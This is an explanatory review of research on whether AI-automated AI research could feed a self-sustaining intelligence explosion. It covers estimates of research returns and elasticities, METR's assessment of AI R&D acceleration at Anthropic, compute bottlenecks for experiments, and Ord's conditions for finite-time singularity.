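| Capable AI adds to research effort | Unknown, but must exceed 0.15 | The value that brings the product to 1 |

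The figure of 6.5 depends on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of a model's ECI score, so each extra point represents the same proportional gain in capability. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in training compute would.

They had almost no direct evidence for the last elasticity, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency are just enough to double research effort, which produces the next doubling of efficiency.

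Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three elasticities about 0.56.

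The survey is the weakest part of this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only how much faster people did their own work. Research effort includes the chips that run experiments, and faster engineers don't increase the number of chips. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Using those figures instead would give 2% to 4% per point.

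The 9% figure may also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over more than a year and the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The return to research, r, matters just as much. If r were 2, the threshold would fall below 8% per point and the loop would already pass it. One estimate listed in the analysis covers every stage of development and has efficiency improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would put r at about 2.1. But research effort may have grown faster than the analysis assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and counting that growth would lower r. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining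 is reasonable, but other published inputs would reverse it.

### More kinds of task, at lower cost

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) of the research organisation GovAI objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of those tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.

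Neither kind of improvement can sustain an acceleration alone, so whether the loop speeds up depends on the slower of the two. If AI gets ever cheaper at programming but can't choose which experiments to run, people still have to choose them, and research soon moves only as fast as they do. If AI learns one new kind of task after another but never gets cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the automated workforce never grows.

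Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns have to be above 1. The efficiency return is r, applied to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and AI lab staff about 2.4-fold, so this return is 1.07.

The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to the length of its METR time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he attributes only 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. After adjusting for how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack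 of progress on another, he estimates a capability return of 3.45.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so he drew all six at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

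The median capability return is well below the central estimate because two of the central inputs are towards the high end of their ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, which in this model means a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It had the lower return in 80% of draws, and in 37% it alone prevented an explosion.

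The rate of efficiency progress is also the most important unknown. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. When the draws are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, 85% of the fastest fifth led to an explosion and none of the slowest fifth did.

Estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. One is based on the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, this gives efficiency growth of 3.2-fold a year, which would make the return about 1.4. Another counts only training improvements that help equally at every scale, and gives growth of 9% a year and a return of about 0.1. Tadepalli pools these with two other estimates, so his 1.07 depends partly on how much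 weight he gives each.

His estimate of returns may also be too high because he counts only staff as research input, although the laboratories were multiplying their chips over the same years. He acknowledges that his model omits experimental compute.

### Why the two calculations differ

Both papers put the return to research close to 1. One finds the loop too weak and the other finds it roughly strong enough because they address different questions.

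Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if AI kept improving in the same way on fixed chips. In Tadepalli's model, AI adds little while most tasks need people, and more as it takes over those tasks. The loop can therefore be unable to sustain itself today but able to later. Cunningham and colleagues also expect it to strengthen.

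The papers also use different evidence. The 9% depends on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. Tadepalli uses past trends and a model of how tasks fit together instead of surveys, which he says requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. His approach is more useful for finding out which future measurements would matter. To judge the state of the loop in 2026, it is more direct to ask how much faster the companies are improving their models.

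### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate how strong the loop was at the company. On 5 November, METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with staff.

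Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings that thezvi reproduces. This is measured on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

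Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before, but they don't contradict this one. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

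METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This makes the speed-up in research larger than it looks. Tadepalli estimates that a little over half of the progress in time horizons came from growth in training compute. If the same was true of Anthropic's earlier progress, and that part has kept its old pace, then everything else must now be improving about three times as fast as before.

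Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI use by itself sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR considers this number very uncertain. It also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has apparently grown over the year.

The doubling may be an overestimate. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

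Outsiders can't check how METR divided the credit. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

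thezvi counts it somewhat in METR's favour that its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety commitments as well as for forecasts. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who credits the investigation to her colleagues, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report where it stands against the policy.

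### How a weak loop can double the pace

A loop can speed up progress a great deal without being self-sustaining, so a doubling of the pace is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop can't sustain an acceleration.

Suppose the product of the three elasticities is 0.5. New staff and chips produce some growth in AI capabilities. The better AI then adds half as much growth again, that extra growth adds a quarter of the original amount, and so on. The total is twice the growth from staff and chips alone. For any product p below 1, the loop multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − p).

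| Product of the elasticities | Growth rate, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 (the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

Before Fermi's pile went critical, when k was below 1, each neutron from outside the chain reaction set off a limited number of further fissions, and that number grew as k approached 1. Similarly, AI progress could become several times faster as the loop strengthened, while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips. If that supply stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

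METR's doubling is therefore about what we would expect from the loop Cunningham and colleagues describe. It doesn't confirm their estimate, because the formula describes growth after it has settled down, and a sudden improvement in AI tools can temporarily speed it up. Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing throughout the year, so we can't tell from its record what would have happened without that growth.

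### Faster workers and faster progress

Some of the other numbers from Anthropic are much larger than two.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Productivity that Anthropic staff reported with the newest internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | About 8 times |
| Productivity that Anthropic staff reported in the Mythos Preview survey, April 2026 | About 4 times |
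| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls of the company's staff on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls it an average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, while Infobae gives 12 as the upper end. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the company.

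METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. In its review of that report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even accurate answers could fit with a doubling. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, its work overall would go only about twice as fast. Progress also speeds up less than research output does, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.2 times as much effort.

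The eightfold increase in code has the same problem, since writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the increase implies for a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double that output in every standard economic model he tried. This was his personal view, and others at METR disagree. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, in which case some of the eightfold increase is not extra work.

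### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also tries to measure automation directly with an index. It divided the research and development behind its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In September, the company reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks the totals cover.

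AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work in the index, but completes none of it autonomously. This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. The index can't measure the pace of progress, however. Claude could lead a task because it works much faster than a person, or because it works at about the same speed while the person does something else. And if the tasks people still do hold up everything else, automating the rest will have little effect.

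thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. The trend is steep enough to take seriously, but a share has to level off before it reaches 100%, and the last tasks may be much harder than the first.

AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. AI has also improved at judging what to do next. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

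OpenAI's measurements are harder to interpret. The share of its research compute that goes to coding models rose 100-fold, but it must have started at 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. The share also measures how much OpenAI uses its models, not how much they speed up its research.

OpenAI's records of completed tasks are more informative. According to an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, the company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a researcher's eight-hour day consisted of 32 such tasks and all of them had to succeed, the models would complete fewer than one day in a hundred. In real work, models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but this calculation shows how much help they still need.

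### Naam's factor of five to ten

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast, and to become superhuman wherever a computer can check the answers, as in formal mathematics. But he also expects diminishing returns to continue, so he doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

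In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Naam's estimate puts the product of the three elasticities between 0.1 and 0.2. Each ECI point would then add only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. This assumption isn't extreme, since putting the gains from METR's survey of technical workers into the same formula makes the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Most of the disagreement between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues could therefore depend on whether one believes Anthropic's staff.

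METR's findings are evidence against a loop this weak. A product between 0.1 and 0.2 would make progress only 11% to 25% faster, but METR estimates that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 70% faster. Naam's estimate is consistent with these findings only if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, or if much of it is a temporary jump from better tools.

Much of Naam's evidence also concerns what AI can do alone. An 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes on OpenAI's research tasks is strong evidence that full automation is not close. It is less informative about how strong the loop is now, because a model that needs help several times an hour can still save its user a lot of time.

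OpenAI's records could be more damaging to Tadepalli's argument. His capability return depends on how fast the time horizon grows, so a short starting horizon makes no difference. That return would fall below 1 if the horizon on real research tasks took more than about 15 months to double. At OpenAI, the horizon in July was about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. If it stayed that flat, the tasks that AI can't do would stop the loop from sustaining itself, however cheap AI became. Seven months is too short a period to establish whether it will stay flat.

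Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, remains undecided. He finds the case well argued but thinks it depends on many assumptions, and he doubts that the answer matters much in practice when AI is already improving so fast. Naam says he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data.

METR looked for signs that the acceleration at Anthropic would soon reach a limit, and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent significant further progress in the next 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the assessment.

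## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stall the loop?

A fixed supply of chips for experiments would cap the speed of AI research if extra researchers couldn't make up for missing chips. Nobody has established whether they could. An estimate based on AI companies' spending gave opposite answers depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Waiting for chips

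Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new way of training a model will work, so they train a small version to find out. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it switched to a million AI researchers without buying more chips, ten researchers would have to share each chip. They might plan and program an experiment in minutes, but most would then have to wait for chips. Better planning would help for a while. But as ideas get harder to find, each improvement takes more experiments, so progress would eventually slow down again.

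AI developers already spend most of their research computing power on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that these runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

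| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. The figures are in dollars, so they overstate how much computation the experiments used, because chips sit idle more often between short runs and failed jobs. The OpenAI estimate also relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

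Even forecasters who expect very fast progress expect experiments to use a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run its AI workers.

A large budget for experiments shows that they are valuable, but other inputs might still be able to replace them. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money efficiently, the fraction it spends on an input equals the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more of that input. This result holds for small changes, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

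### How well can researchers replace chips?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the formula that economists usually use, with equal weights on the two inputs, research effort is:

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL). The table shows what happens if K stays at 1 and L rises from 1.

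| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Cap on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | 250,000 times | none |

A fixed supply of computing power puts a hard cap on research effort only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1. The cap limits the speed of progress rather than the level AI can reach, because efficiency would keep improving even with research effort at its maximum. Duplicated work makes the maximum speed-up in progress smaller than the maximum increase in effort. With λ at 0.6, 32 times the effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

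Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a loop with fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop still accelerates when r is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, because doubling AI labour no longer doubles research effort. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

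The same kind of cap appears in a 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as the foundation of the economics of RSI. In this model, output depends on many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve eventually limit growth, however quickly machines do the others.

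This builds on an observation William Baumol made in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. As factories became more productive, their goods became cheaper compared with live music. Activities that are hard to speed up can therefore take a growing share of total spending, even though nothing about them has got worse.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 1,000 times as fast, the project still takes just over five weeks, which is only about twice as fast. This is the first row of the table, and it has the same form as Amdahl's law in computing. Making experiments 1% faster would have shortened the original project by about 0.5%, but it shortens the AI-assisted project by almost 1%, because experiments now take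 up almost all of the time.

If Tadepalli's model included running experiments as another essential task, and the supply of chips for them was fixed, research would have a maximum speed even after AI had taken over every other task.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. During those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company trying to limit its costs should respond by using more compute per employee, and the elasticity can be inferred from how much more it uses.

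For example, suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share of its spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much compute per employee, so the share rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 41% more, and the share falls.

Whitfill and Wu took wage data from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

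They then estimated two versions of the model. The first uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and chips would be easy to substitute for each other. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

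The two versions disagree because computation got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment with that model costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Either they needed computation, and were buying more of it when it had become cheap and could replace labour, or they needed frontier-sized experiments, and were paying more for them because they couldn't do without them.

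The estimate of zero has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The size of the fraction doesn't affect the results, but keeping it constant means that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. They were therefore estimating the effect of something that never varies in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction has changed.

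The high estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 by only about one standard error. They also point out that if total compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer. All of these estimates rest on fewer than 30 company-years of data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

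Estimates from other industries are mostly below 1. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these estimates imply that unlimited labour with fixed capital would speed up output by 2 to 100 times. A common estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a cap of about five in the table.

Forethought gives several reasons why these figures are a poor guide to AI research. The figures usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automated research could raise it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. They also tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and automated researchers might do this in weeks instead of decades.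 These are good reasons to distrust a precise cap taken from manufacturing, but they don't show that AI research has no cap.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Researchers could reduce their need for chips by running smaller experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether results from very small language models can be used to predict how larger ones will behave. They fitted the relationship between size and performance on models with 4 million to 34 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

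The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each small model's settings, such as how far its parameters move at each step of training. With four combinations of settings at each size, no pattern was visible. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so even hundreds of runs take little computing power. Plentiful AI labour could also do such thorough tuning well.

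However, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 650 times as many as the largest model in this test. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models. They recommend using small experiments to understand how a design changes with size, rather than to predict exact results. They also expect research on training data to need different methods.

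Choosing better experiments would also save chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. Human experts and AI models worked on the same eight research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip. They could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone.

The best human expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach an equally good result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For this kind of work, replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 would save as much time as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. Among the best models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same were true of frontier research, better choices could make up for a fixed supply of chips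 for some time.

But the problems had quick feedback and easily checked answers, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying. The quality of the models' final results has also doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, while their use of chip time has improved much faster. Reaching a known level of performance sooner is useful, but the loop also needs improvements beyond that level.

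Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and Forethought notes that they have done so in the past. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. If AI researchers also take half as much compute to run, labour doubles too. Because both inputs have doubled, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution is, and the threshold for acceleration returns to an r of 1. This argument is the strongest reply to the objection, provided that researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability.

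### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

More efficient algorithms may not let a company run more useful experiments, because it will also use those algorithms to train a more capable frontier model. If the next useful experiments have to be close to the scale of that model, each one still takes as much compute as before. The number it can run depends on how much compute it has for research compared with its largest training run, and better software doesn't change that ratio.

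Forethought objects that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, but it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute over that period, so the world could run fewer of these experiments each year. The doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic also counts against an elasticity of zero, at least today. However, the supply of chips was growing in both cases, so neither shows what would happen if it were fixed.

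Part of the past progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce these gains by removing individual innovations from small models. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain combined, and the researchers estimated that others from the literature added less than another tenfold.

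They traced much of the missing gain to algorithms that help more as models get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which almost all language models now use. Transformers were about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. At the scale of leading models in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 77-fold.

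Small experiments can make the most valuable ideas look only modestly useful. In 2020, an OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers with more compute should spend it mainly on making models larger, and much less on training them with more data. Developers who followed this advice trained several large models on too little data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in Kaplan's experiments.

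But Gundlach and colleagues also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, even though their own models had fewer than 30 million parameters. A researcher who compares several small sizes can notice a growing advantage that would be invisible at one size. It is harder to tell whether the advantage will continue at sizes nobody has tried. Gundlach and colleagues already knew that transformers had worked at large scale, but someone testing a new idea wouldn't know whether it would.

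The results also affect estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from this research showing that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Their own calculation uses threefold growth, which gives an r of 1. With 1.5-fold growth, r would have been only about 0.4.

They also suggest a reason the past may overstate how much fixed compute would slow progress. Developers had ever more chips, so they looked for algorithms that made good use of them. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute, as many academics already do. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many such algorithms exist.

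Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow a large acceleration before the cap started to matter much. It bases this largely on thinking through, and discussing with AI researchers, what an almost unlimited workforce could do. The exact value within this range makes a noticeable difference fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, research effort is 32 times as high at an elasticity of 1 but only ten times as high at 0.83. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite limited compute at 10% to 40%. It defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

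### How to find out

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the company data, where labour, compute and model size all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

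The survey would measure how valuable each input is at present, but would provide very little evidence about whether there is a cap. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. Managers could not guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Multiplying labour by 100 raises effort twofold, tenfold and thirtyfold respectively, which even a rough experiment could distinguish. That experiment would need AI labour, since no company could multiply a human team by 100 for a test.

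An experiment to test whether a compute shortage would stall progress would have to vary compute separately from labour, because progress can also stall when a team runs out of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. That money covered both the agents and the chips for their experiments, so the plateau isn't clear evidence of a compute shortage.

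Finally, someone would have to try the teams' best ideas on a much larger model than any of the teams had used, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that. If ideas from teams with small budgets held up as well at that size as ideas from teams with large budgets, experiments would not have to grow along with the largest models.

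## How quickly can one round of improvement follow another?

Even with all the chips it wanted, a company would have to design, train, test and deploy a better AI before that AI could help build the next one. If these rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, AI progress can still speed up enormously, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. A round takes months for a new frontier model, and nobody knows how much shorter it could get.

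### Faster computers that design faster computers

Computer scientists studied loops in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last long before AI did any research. In the 1980s, the cost of computing halved about every four years. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) predicted that the cost would halve every two years once AI could do as much research as all human computer scientists combined.

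Ord gives a simpler version of this model. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. Each time the computers double in speed, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Solomonoff's own equations, AI takes over more gradually, and the time to infinity depends on spending. That time is 4.62 years if one year's budget buys AI equal to the whole human research community at the starting price, and 21.51 years with a hundredth of that budget. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. But he thought the research community could very likely grow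 at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) considered a loop in which computers produce knowledge and knowledge makes computers faster. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies their speed, which makes the speed infinite at a finite date. He called this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. Growth was only exponential when he made speed proportional to knowledge, but speed again became infinite at a finite date when he made it proportional to the square of knowledge.

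Whether the total time is finite depends on how much faster the computers get each round. If the computers in round n are n times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the original time. The total grows without limit, even though the time per round shrinks towards zero. If the computers are n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. With a first round of two years, infinitely many rounds would then fit into about 3.3 years.

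A small change to a growth equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried a quantity x that grows at a rate of x(1 + log x). Like the quantity in the A log A equation that Ord considers, x never reaches infinity, but it does if the logarithm is squared.

### Ord's theorem

Equations like these are smooth, and so is the one that gives the threshold for r. They let every improvement speed up research the moment it appears. Ord instead treats progress as a series of steps. He calls the length of round n its generation time, Tₙ, and the capability it adds is ΔAₙ. Growth is singular if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

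- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times taken by successive rounds of improvement add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains from all the rounds have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. But if the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and together they take capability past every level.

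Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose every round takes a month and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 2. Capability rises to 4, then 16, then 256, and after ten rounds it has 309 digits, but it will still be finite at every later date. If instead each round adds just one unit but takes 10% less time than the last, capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

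This is why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time. In the tenth of those monthly rounds, capability doubles 512 times, or about once every 86 minutes. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays at one month, so there is no singularity.

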